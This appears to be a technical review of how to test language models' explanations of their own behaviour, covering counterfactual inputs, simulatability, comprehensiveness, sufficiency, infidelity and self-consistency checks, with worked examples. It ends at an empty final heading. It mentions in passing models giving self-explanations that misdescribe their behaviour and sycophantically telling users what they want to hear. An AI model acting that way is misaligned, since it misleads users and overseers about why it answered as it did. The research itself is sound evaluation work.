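# How to evaluate explanations of a language model's behaviour when each kind of explanation needs its own test

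## What functional explanations are and why no single test fits them all

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Its users often want to know why a certain input led to a certain output. Researchers offer explanations, and the models themselves produce them when asked. A *functional explanation* describes in words how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, for example, "It answered B because the user suggested B." A functional explanation written by the same model that gave the answer is a *self-explanation*.

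Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim. The model says yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too, and an evaluator can check by asking it. If the model answers no, its explanation misled the user about how it behaves, even though "no" is the right answer (starfish crawl).

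### Inputs, internals and training

"Why did the model answer yes?" can also be a question about what happens inside the network. Some explanations are about a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to explain the results of activation patching, which alters one component of a network to see whether the output changes. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model continues with "France". The researchers replaced activations at a chosen layer and word position with those from a parallel sentence about Rome, then checked whether the continuation changed, for instance to "Italy". Such an explanation identifies a specific place in the network. *Mechanistic?* (2024) draws the same boundary in its narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability, which covers the study of causes among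 a network's intermediate representations and excludes behavioural tests that use only inputs and outputs.

The question can also be about training. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that replied in Russian to an English prompt. Researchers had traced this to faulty data used in fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set of examples. The data paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. This is a good explanation, and someone who wants to repair the model needs it, but a user can't predict from it alone which English prompts will get a Russian reply next.

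All three accounts of the dolphin answer could be true at once. One layer of the network may retrieve the fact that dolphins live in water, and the training text may have included many swimming dolphins. But only the functional account directly supports a prediction about starfish. Karvonen and colleagues similarly treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the input can test, and they set aside internal computation and training data.

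The phrase "functional explanation" is not standard, so readers have to match it to the terms used in other papers. Karvonen and colleagues refer to "behavioral" claims and "causal" self-explanations. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the descriptions that models give of themselves by their object (internal mechanisms, behaviours, uncertainty or weights) and by whether they compare two inputs or summarise many. For example, "I would refuse this request but not that one" compares two inputs, while "I am honest" summarises many. Both are about behaviour, so both are functional explanations in the sense used here. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses "functional" differently, for the view that an explanation is useful insofar as it helps someone predict the model.

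The word *counterfactual* also has two uses. It usually means an altered input, such as the starfish question, that an evaluator gives the model to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some authors also use it for a kind of explanation, better called an "edited input", in which the model itself supplies an altered input that would have changed its answer.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

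Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work repeats. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input instead of its reasoning. The newer wording fits functional explanations better, because "all aquatic animals swim", read as a functional explanation, does not specify how the model gets from the question to its answer.

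An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. A marine biologist would find "all aquatic animals swim" a poor reason, but if the model also answers yes about starfish, oysters and corals, the explanation was faithful and the model is wrong about animals. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, and GPT-4 answered no when asked about that. Across all their questions, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how often it led readers to predict the model's other answers correctly.

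Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the judges understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. They are almost as wary of asking whether explanations help people at their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights reflected nothing about how the model decided.

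The true cause of a model's behaviour is, in a sense, on record, since a computer produced it. Chen and colleagues remark that a model's raw weights, the numbers that training has set, are a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, but that no human could use them to predict anything. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy write in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that models are too complex for people to analyse by hand, and that outsiders can often reach a model only through an interface that takes and returns text.

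Asking the model to explain itself does not obviously solve this problem. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model writes its explanations by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about how it arrived at those answers. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' own explanations helped an observer predict them better than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones, and took this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training one model to predict another, and found that it did as well as the model predicting itself. Even if models have some self-knowledge, their explanations of themselves are hypotheses that still need testing.

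Evaluators can test what an explanation implies. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. *Simulatability* is how well an observer who has read an explanation can make such predictions, and there are formal ways to measure it. If the explanation is that the model follows the rule "all aquatic animals swim", it implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. Neither answer is conclusive. A yes also fits the rule "all animals swim", or a model that answers yes to everything. A no counts against the explanation, unless the model does not treat starfish as aquatic animals. One counterfactual reduces the number of possible explanations, and a well-chosen second one reduces it further.

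### Six explanations of one answer

The starfish question works because of the form of the explanation. If the model had explained the same "yes" answer differently, the evaluator would have needed to change something else.

| Kind of explanation | Example, for a yes to "Do dolphins swim?" | A test that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| List of important words | "The important words were 'dolphins' and 'swim'." | Blank out those words. The model should be unable to answer. |
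| Redacted input | "Do REDACTED swim?" | Run the redacted question. The model should be unable to answer. |
| Edited input that would change the answer | "I would have answered no to 'Do sparrows swim?'" | Run exactly that question. The answer should be no. |
| Free-text reason | "All aquatic animals swim." | Ask about another aquatic animal. The answer should be yes. |
| Appeal to a fact | "Dolphins have tails built for swimming." | Find out which other animals have such tails according to the model, and ask about those. |
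| Appeal to the model's own habit | "I usually answer yes to short questions about animals." | Ask many short questions about animals, including some where yes is wrong. |

Madsen and colleagues define the word list, the redaction and the edited input, and give each its own check. The free-text reason and the appeal to a fact overlap, because even the starfish test depends on starfish living in water, which neither the question nor the explanation states. The appeal to habit can be right, even though it sounds like an excuse. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that was converting a user's code to the programming language MATLAB and replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The best explanation they found was that the model had a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB. The same thing happened with other MATLAB prompts they tested, but never with R or JavaScript.

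Now suppose the evaluator asks only about starfish, and the model answers no. This counts against the free-text reason. It doesn't count against the word list, since "dolphins" may well have been an important word whether or not another animal gets a different answer. It doesn't test the edited input, which was about sparrows, and the model can still "usually" answer yes despite one exception.

Suppose instead that the evaluator blanks out "dolphins" and the model still answers yes. This counts against the word list and the redaction, which both imply that the model cannot answer without the word. It has little bearing on "all aquatic animals swim", because the question no longer contains an animal to apply the rule to, and it slightly supports the habit. Because the same result can count against one explanation and in favour of another, the evaluator cannot interpret a score from the blanking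 test without knowing which kind of explanation is being tested.

This happens outside toy examples. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to language models that still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers remove every word that expresses one, perhaps because the models fall back on internal knowledge. A removal test will then reject an explanation that lists those words, probably correctly, but it can't assess an explanation that cites the internal knowledge. Free-text reasons raise a more basic problem. As Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, an evaluator can delete highlighted words from an input but can't delete a free-text reason, because it isn't part of the input. Evaluators often insert a word into the input instead and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word.

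Even when explanations take the same form, one test cannot replace another. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness for step-by-step reasoning, then scored them on other measures. The gains did not carry over consistently. Sun concludes that the measures capture different properties and that evaluators should use them together.

Hong and Roth would object that one test, simulatability, fits every kind of explanation. One can turn any explanation into sentences, show them to a predictor (a person or model that guesses the explained model's outputs) and see whether the guesses improve. They did this for three models on questions about short passages. Sentences that named the most important word changed the predictor's accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction, while the models' step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

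That is a fair comparison of how much each form helps with those questions, but it is weaker evidence about whether the word lists were true. The predictor had to guess the answer to a different question about the same passage, and a word that decided the first answer may be irrelevant to the second. So even when every form of explanation gets the same test, the evaluator still has to match the altered input to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues, who also use simulatability, acknowledge that an evaluation's validity depends on the choice of counterfactuals.

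### The order of work

An evaluator who starts from the explanation, and only then looks for a metric, will work in roughly this order.

1. State what the explanation implies, and for which inputs. For the dolphin answer, the model should answer yes about any animal that it treats as aquatic.
2. Choose counterfactuals that bear on that claim. Word lists, redactions and edited inputs nearly dictate their own. For a free-text reason the evaluator can plant a cause whose effect is known. An appeal to a fact calls for a check of what else the model holds to be true, and an appeal to habit calls for a wide spread of prompts.
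3. Choose a metric and a baseline, which is the result without the explanation. Someone who knows only that the model answered yes about dolphins may guess yes about starfish as well, so the explanation earns credit only for what it adds to that guess. A single run is rarely enough, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to each prompt.
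4. Check the tools. Another language model often writes the altered questions, predicts the answers or grades the results, and it can go wrong at each of these. A predictor that knows starfish crawl may predict a no whatever the explanation implies.

When a model does something odd that nobody planned, researchers need to come up with an explanation worth testing before they do any of these jobs.

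## Stating what the explanation claims before choosing a metric

Suppose a user adds "I think it's B" to a multiple-choice question, the model answers B, and someone explains, "It answered B because the user suggested B." An evaluator then finds that the model picks B in 90% of runs with the suggestion and in 60% of runs without it. If the explanation meant that the suggestion made B more likely, it was right. If it meant that the model would otherwise have picked something else, it was wrong more often than not. If it meant that the model goes along with whatever users suggest, these runs aren't enough to test it, because they all used one question.

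An evaluator who chooses a metric before stating what the explanation claims also chooses one of these meanings, usually without noticing. Shanklin and colleagues' notation makes that choice explicit. They developed it for explanations that identify parts of the input, either as a plain list or with a weight on each part, but it also helps with explanations written in sentences.

### Three choices inside a metric

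Start with the model's score for the answer that needs explaining, usually the probability that it gives to that answer. Write $s(x)$ for the score on the original input $x$. To test an explanation $e$, the evaluator alters the input, runs the model again and compares the new score with the old one. That leaves three things to decide:

- which altered inputs to use, and how often to use each ($\nu$)
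- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour ($\ell$)
- how to combine the results of all the comparisons into one number ($\mathcal{A}$)

Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices together a specification, $\Sigma$, and define the faithfulness of an explanation as

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\right]$$

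To compute the formula, we draw comparisons $\omega$ from the distribution $\nu$, grade each one with the rule $\ell$, and combine the grades with $\mathcal{A}$. A higher result means a more faithful explanation. They call the formula a faithfulness functional. The subscripts show that the comparisons and the grading rule can both depend on the input and the explanation.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the text snippets that support each answer. It defines two common metrics. Let $R$ be the words that an explanation identifies.

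*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in score when the evaluator deletes those words, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$. A large drop is good for the explanation, because it means that the model depended on them. *Sufficiency* is the drop when the evaluator keeps those words and deletes everything else, $s(x) - s(x^{R})$. Here a small drop is good, because it means that the named words were nearly enough by themselves. (The name invites mistakes, since a lower "sufficiency" means a more sufficient set of words.)

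Both metrics use a single comparison, so the mean $\mathcal{A}$ has no effect. For comprehensiveness, $\nu$ always returns the input without $R$, and $\ell$ is the old score minus the new one. For sufficiency, $\nu$ returns $R$ alone, and $\ell$ is the new score minus the old one, so that higher is better.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric for explanations that give every input feature a weight. The weights, $\phi$, amount to a forecast: if the evaluator subtracts some perturbation $I$ from the input, the score should fall by $\phi^{\top} I$. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that forecast over a distribution $\mu$ of perturbations:

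$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

If 1 marks a word as present and 0 marks it as absent, subtracting a perturbation deletes words, and the forecast is the sum of the deleted words' weights. In the functional, $\nu$ is the evaluator's choice of perturbations, $\ell$ is the negative squared error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is again the mean.

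Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form and find that some are closely related. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, a metric from image recognition, score each comparison the same way and average the scores. They differ only in the comparisons they use, since the second metric disturbs more and more of the top-ranked features instead of deleting one set.

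The evaluator also must not use the model's responses to decide which comparisons to include. This rules out running a hundred altered inputs and keeping the ten that suit the explanation, as well as searching for the one input that damages it most. Such a search is a good way to find a counterexample, but it doesn't produce a score that can be compared with others.

The same choices apply to a sentence such as "All aquatic animals swim", where the word "all" affects how the evaluator should combine the results. If the model outputs "yes" for 19 of 20 animals, the average is 95%, which would be excellent support for "aquatic animals usually swim". To test "all", the evaluator should instead use the lowest result, which is zero.

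### Rankings that reverse

The choice of metric can reverse which of two explanations looks more faithful. For example, a model might rate film reviews, with three words in one review affecting its score for "positive". A and B are strong words of praise, and C is milder. The score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if A, B or both are present, plus 0.2 if C is present, so the full review scores 0.9. One explanation names A and another names C.

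| Word named | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The explanation that names A scores higher on sufficiency, and the one that names C scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because A is nearly enough for the verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on A, since B can take its place.

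Longer explanations don't solve this problem. If each one may name two words, A and C together score best on sufficiency (a drop of 0, against 0.2 for A and B), while A and B score best on comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.6, against 0.2 for A and C). An explanation that names all three words gets the best possible score on both metrics but gives the reader no information. Scores are only comparable between explanations of the same length, so DeYoung and colleagues cut ranked lists of words to the average length of the snippets that people had marked, or average over several fixed lengths.

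Their own results contain the same kind of reversal. They compared several ways of ranking the words in an input. One uses attention, the weights that a network gives to words as it combines them. Another uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a tiny change in each word's representation. On movie reviews, gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) and attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). The same pattern appeared in five of the seven datasets. The gaps never exceed 0.05, so chance may account for some of them, though it is less likely to have produced the same pattern five times. The two metrics sometimes agree. A third method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, came first on both metrics in six datasets.

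Infidelity can rank the same two sets of weights differently depending on which words the evaluator deletes. In the film review example, the weights for A, B and C might be (0, 0, 0.2) in one set and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) in the other. If the evaluator deletes one word at a time, the true drops are 0, 0 and 0.2. The first set predicts them perfectly, and the second has an infidelity of 0.06. If the evaluator deletes A and B together, the true drop is 0.6. The second set predicts this perfectly, and the first has an infidelity of 0.36.

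Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. When features are deleted one at a time, the best weight for each feature is the amount the score drops when it is deleted. With a certain mixture of larger deletions, the best weights are *Shapley values*, which divide a joint effect among the features that produce it. The second set of weights above consists of Shapley values, with A and B splitting their 0.6. The evaluator's choice of perturbations therefore nearly determines which explanation method scores best.

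### Incomplete, contested or just hard to measure

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate, but that it can't be applied until the explanation makes a definite claim. For example, "the important word was A" can mean that A was enough to produce the answer or that the answer depended on A. They think the choice between these meanings should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

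A developer who wants to remove an unwanted answer by cutting a phrase from the prompt needs comprehensiveness, which tests whether the answer depends on that phrase. A developer who worries that the phrase can produce the answer by itself needs sufficiency. In later work that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, Jacovi and Goldberg take a different approach and ask what causal story people read into the explanation.

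Metrics can disagree even without measurement error. In the film-review example, the score is known exactly for every combination of words, yet the ranking still reverses. If the metrics were all noisy measurements of the same thing, better measurement should bring them together, but it can't in this case.

Noise can also make metrics disagree. Deleting a word leaves broken text that the model may rarely have seen in training, and the model may react to the broken text instead of the missing word. The evaluator also has to decide what to put in the gap, and Shanklin and colleagues concede that this choice can be part of the claim in one setting and part of the measurement in another. When two metrics disagree, it makes sense to repeat the runs and vary the filler first. If they still disagree, the claim is probably the cause.

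The other possibility, which is harder to dismiss, is that people mean different things by "faithful", as they do by "fair" or "private". Sun, for instance, judges an explanation by whether it captures the intermediate computations that influenced the output. Under that definition, every test of behaviour is a proxy for faithfulness.

Two versions of the film-review model could give the same score to every possible review yet work differently. One looks for A first and checks for B only if A is missing, while the other looks for both at once. The explanation "A convinced it" describes how the first version worked and is at best incomplete for the second. Someone who cares about the reasoning will rate the explanation differently for the two versions, but no test that only changes inputs and reads outputs can tell the versions apart.

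Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, namely the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their conditions for including a metric rule out any other standard. The grading rule may use no information about the model except those two scores, and they leave out methods that retrain the model for the test. They do limit their conclusion to explanations that list or weight parts of the input, and for those explanations I see no good reply to their argument about missing claims.

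 For functional explanations the problem is mild in any case, because they claim nothing about the order in which a model checks its words.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the principal reasons. In its official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

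Many lenders now score applicants with machine-learning models, so these notices have become explanations of model outputs. Shanklin and colleagues use them to find out how far a real setting narrows the choice of metric. They examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of past borrowing, for example, might become "credit history".
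2. Pick a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and average how much each factor changes the score. This is a form of Shapley value.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

When the procedure is rewritten as a faithfulness functional, it replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. A notice scores well if the case for denial weakens most when the replaced group contains many of the factors listed in the notice.

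There is a fairly clear case for comparing a refused applicant with someone who was just good enough to be approved. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. It is also supposed to teach applicants where they fell short, and the gap between them and an outstanding borrower is a poor guide to that. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses all applicants, so the purpose of the notices supports a borderline reference more strongly than the rules do. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a borderline reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

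Shapley values can mislead applicants when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice that lists only the top two factors names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

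Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is given any weight, as with words A and B in the film review. The law requires the lender to disclose every principal reason but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect, so someone has to choose a method and defend it.

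Evaluators of language models seldom have guidance on what their explanations are for, since no regulator has told them. They can still write down who will use an explanation and what that person will do with it.

### One change or many inputs

A credit notice concerns one applicant, but explanations of language models often move from one case to a general trait. For example, "it answered B because the user suggested B" becomes "it is sycophantic", meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Pres and colleagues call an explanation that compares two inputs a *counterfactual explanation*, and one that summarises behaviour across many inputs a "property description", or *property claim*.

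The distinction also applies to a model's statements about its confidence. "I am more confident about this question than that one" compares two inputs, while "My accuracy on maths questions is about 70%" is a property claim, which has to be checked on many questions with known answers.

Pres and colleagues want to cover both kinds, and much else, with one general consistency function. It takes any set of inputs and the model's outputs, and returns a higher value the better the inputs and outputs fit together. In many of their examples, the function checks a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. It returns 0 if the model follows the rule and −1 if it doesn't. For the explanation about the user's suggestion, the rule is that if the inputs differ only in whether they include the suggestion, the output must be B with it and something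 else without it.

An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so an explanation in this form is consistent with every input outside its scope. For example, a question about camels counts as consistent with "all aquatic animals swim" because camels aren't aquatic. Including such inputs inflates the average score, so evaluators should count only the inputs to which the claim applies.

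Pres and colleagues consider the objection that the general function only moves the difficulty into specifying the relation. They reply that specifying how two answers should relate is often easier than specifying the right answer to each question. Detecting an inconsistency is also easier than writing a consistent answer, and language models can do much of the detecting and can generate related inputs.

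That is a good reply for their main purpose, training, because one can require a model to give the same answer to two users with different opinions without knowing the right answer. It is less convincing for testing explanations. Pres and colleagues' function for a model's step-by-step reasoning returns 0 if the reasoning explains the difference between two inputs, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as explaining the difference. If a language model makes that judgement, it interprets the claim afresh for every pair of inputs, and nobody writes the interpretation down. The three choices in the faithfulness functional are useful because they leave less unspecified.

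High consistency can also be easy to achieve. Pres and colleagues warn that training may produce models whose answers are so cautious that they never contradict each other, so they would combine consistency with other training goals. An explanation can similarly be too vague to contradict anything, since "my answer depended on the question" is consistent with any behaviour. Training can also raise consistency by changing either a model's descriptions of its behaviour or the behaviour itself. An evaluator therefore has to keep the model fixed, because otherwise a false explanation can become true during the test.

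### Three kinds of explanation in one study

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes explainers, which are models trained to answer three kinds of question about a target model. Each kind of question needed its own experiment to establish the right answer.

The first kind of explanation describes a feature, which here means a direction in the space of a network's activations. The network's activity along that direction is strong for some texts and weak for others. A description might be "city names". To test it, the researchers ran the target model on many texts and recorded where the feature was active. A second model, the simulator, read only the description and guessed where the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the recorded activity.

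For the second kind, activation patching, the explainer had to predict whether replacing certain activations would change the target's output, and what the new output would be. For the third, input ablation, multiple-choice questions included a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what.

| Kind of explanation | Score | Target model trained to explain itself | Different model trained to explain it | Target model without training |
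|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Correlation with real activity, times 100 | 45.1 | 40.6 | 36.4 (best of five settings) |
| Activation patching | Predictions exactly right, % | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | Predictions exactly right, % | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The target model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in the first row and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in the other two. Readers can compare results along a row but not down a column. For example, the scores of 83.4 and 45.1 don't show that models explain the effects of hints almost twice as well as they describe features, because one is a percentage of correct predictions and the other is a correlation.

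A language model also scored the feature descriptions on how closely they matched reference labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The explainers had been trained on these labels. On this second score, Llama's descriptions of its own features got 76.2 out of 100, and the reference labels got 100 by definition. On the simulator's score, the reference labels got 43.3, while the learned descriptions got 45.1 or 45.6, depending on the training method. The margin is modest, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8, but the learned descriptions did at least as well as the labels used to train the explainers.

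This is probably because many of the labels were wrong. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label described technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts", but still lost marks. When the researchers reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero for similarity, they attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor labels and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active so rarely that they are hard to describe. Only about 27% were mistakes by the explainer. The similarity score measures agreement with a label, while the simulator's score measures whether a description predicts the feature's activity, so the simulator's score is the one to trust for a claim such as "this feature is active on city names".

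Of the three kinds of explanation, only the predictions about hints are functional, since the other two concern activations. The researchers scored predictions of whether the answer would change separately from predictions of what it would change to. Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had aimed for a roughly even split between cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't. It predicted the answer correctly in 96.4% of the cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% of those where it did. Testing Qwen mainly on hints that made no difference would therefore have led an evaluator to overestimate how well it explains behaviour.

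### From claim to test

Before running a test, the evaluator should also know which result would count against the explanation, and the threshold is rarely zero. In one dataset that DeYoung and colleagues used, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, a random ranking of words had a sufficiency of 0.005. Lower is better, so it beat attention (0.022) and gradients (0.031). A small drop in the score was therefore no evidence that a method had found the words that mattered. The table pairs each claim with a test and, where the metric needs one, a comparison like this random ranking.

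| What the explanation claims | Counterfactual | Metric | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These words were enough for the answer. | Keep these words and delete the rest. | Sufficiency | The score falls as far as it does with the same number of random words. |
| The answer depended on these words. | Delete these words. | Comprehensiveness | The score falls no further than it does without the same number of random words. |
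| Each word contributed this much. | Delete words and groups of words from a list drawn up in advance. | Infidelity | The weights predict the drops no better than equal weights do. |
| This edited input would have changed the answer to no. | Run exactly that input. | Share of runs that give no | The model keeps its original answer. |
| Without the hint, the answer would have been C. | Delete the hint. | Two scores: whether the answer changes, and whether it becomes C | The answer stays the same or becomes something other than C. |
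| The user's suggestion made B more likely. | Run the question with and without the suggestion. | Difference in how often the model picks B | The model picks B equally often. |
| The model followed the rule "all aquatic animals swim". | Ask about other animals that the model treats as aquatic. | Lowest rate of yes for any animal | The model reliably answers no about one of them. |
| The model relied on a fact that it knows. | Find cases where the fact holds, according to the model, and cases where it doesn't. | Difference in answers between the two groups | The answers are the same in both groups. |
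| The model has a general habit. | Run many prompts of the kind that the explanation describes, and many of other kinds. | Rate of the behaviour in each group | The behaviour is no more common in the group that the explanation describes. |

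## Testing word lists, redactions and edited inputs

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model's score for its answer, which outsiders often can't see. An evaluator could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Madsen and colleagues report that other researchers tried this with ChatGPT and got badly calibrated numbers, and that ChatGPT resisted calling a text positive or negative once important words were missing. They built their own tests on that resistance. An evaluator can allow the model to answer "unknown", blank out the words it listed as important, and check whether it then answers "unknown".

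A *self-consistency check* compares a model's explanation with the model's later behaviour. The model first classifies a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. In a new conversation, it reads the review again and writes an explanation. In another new conversation, it classifies an altered version of the review. The classification prompt is the same both times and includes a note that words may be missing and the option to answer "unknown", so a change in the answer can't come from a change in the prompt.

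The final classification needs a fresh conversation because a model that has just read "make this review negative" may call the result negative for that reason alone. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models' answers to edited inputs depended significantly on whether the original answer and the editing instructions were still in the conversation.

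### What goes back to the model

To test a *word list*, the evaluator asks the model for the most important words in a review, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". A program then replaces each listed word with a marker for missing text, which keeps the sentence more grammatical than deletion would. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review's sentiment.

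A long list of words passes easily. In one example from Madsen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had to decide whether a news sentence supported the statement that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage capacity to 250MB. The model's list of important words included Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which the sentence mentioned only as rivals. When the whole list was blanked out, the model answered "unknown", so the list passed, although the rivals' names probably had nothing to do with the original answer.

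A list can also pass because the text has gaps, regardless of which words are missing. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural text can make a model refuse a task. A model would pass with every list if it answered "unknown" to any text with gaps, and would always fail if it never answered "unknown". Blanking out the same number of random words would expose both problems.

For a *redaction*, the model itself blanks out the important words in the review, and the evaluator feeds the result back to it. The criterion for passing is the same as for a word list. Madsen and colleagues thought this form might be easier for language models, since they are good at copying text. A model could cheat by blanking out everything. The researchers accept that such a redaction would count as faithful, though useless to a reader, but they did not see models do this.

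Redactions and word lists got similar scores in the researchers' experiments. The researchers take this as evidence that the markers do no harm, because a model is unlikely to find its own redacted text strange. This evidence is fairly weak, since both kinds of text contain the same markers and could confuse the model in the same way.

For an *edited input*, the evaluator asks the model to reverse the review's sentiment with as few edits as possible. The evaluator then feeds the edited review back to the model, and it passes if the model gives it the requested label. If the model wrongly classified a positive review as negative, it can falsely pass by returning the review unchanged when asked for a negative version. Madsen and colleagues therefore keep only the texts that the model classified correctly. They don't penalise a model for rewriting the whole review, which is the more serious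 problem.

### One review through all three checks

Suppose a model classifies this review as positive: "The acting was superb and I smiled all the way home." Either "superb" or "smiled" is enough for that classification. The model outputs "unknown" if both words are missing and "neutral" if something unpleasant replaces one of them.

| Form | The model's explanation | What goes back | New answer | Result |
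|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | "superb" | The acting was ____ and I smiled all the way home. | Positive | Fails |
| Redaction | The acting was ____ and I ____ all the way home. | The same text | Unknown | Passes |
| Edited input, target "negative" | The acting was dreadful and I smiled all the way home. | The same text | Neutral | Fails |

The word list fails because it is incomplete, even though "superb" was enough for a positive answer. The list "superb, smiled" would have passed. The edited input fails because it changes only one of the two words. The model could have passed by writing "I hated every minute of this film", but the user would not have learned which words had mattered. "The acting was dreadful and I grumbled all the way home" would also have passed, and the user could have identified both words from it.

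In a similar case, Llama 2 70B classified a real review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly as negative, and listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words. It still answered "negative" when both were blanked out, perhaps because the reviewer also complained that the film seemed to be set in America and that Kelly had an Irish accent. When Madsen and colleagues asked for a redaction, the model blanked out "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst" in place, and failed again. When they asked for an edited input with as few changes as possible, it wrote a new review recommending the film as a "must-see". This was the only explanation of the three that passed, although a reader could learn the least from it.

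### Which form did best

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five models from 2023: two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, and Mistral 7B. On film reviews, edited inputs passed most often for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Results also varied by task. Llama 2 70B did well with edited inputs only on film reviews, and with word lists only on simple questions about where a character was and on judging whether one text supports another. Rewording the prompts made little difference to this model's results, so the prompts' wording doesn't explain the pattern.

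These models are long out of date, so Falcon 40B's success with one form of explanation is no reason to choose that form today. But the best model still depends on the form. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether pairs of database records described the same thing, such as the same camera. ChatGPT-5 was best at scoring the importance of each part of the records, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet was best at editing the records so that its own answer changed.

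### Training a model on all three forms

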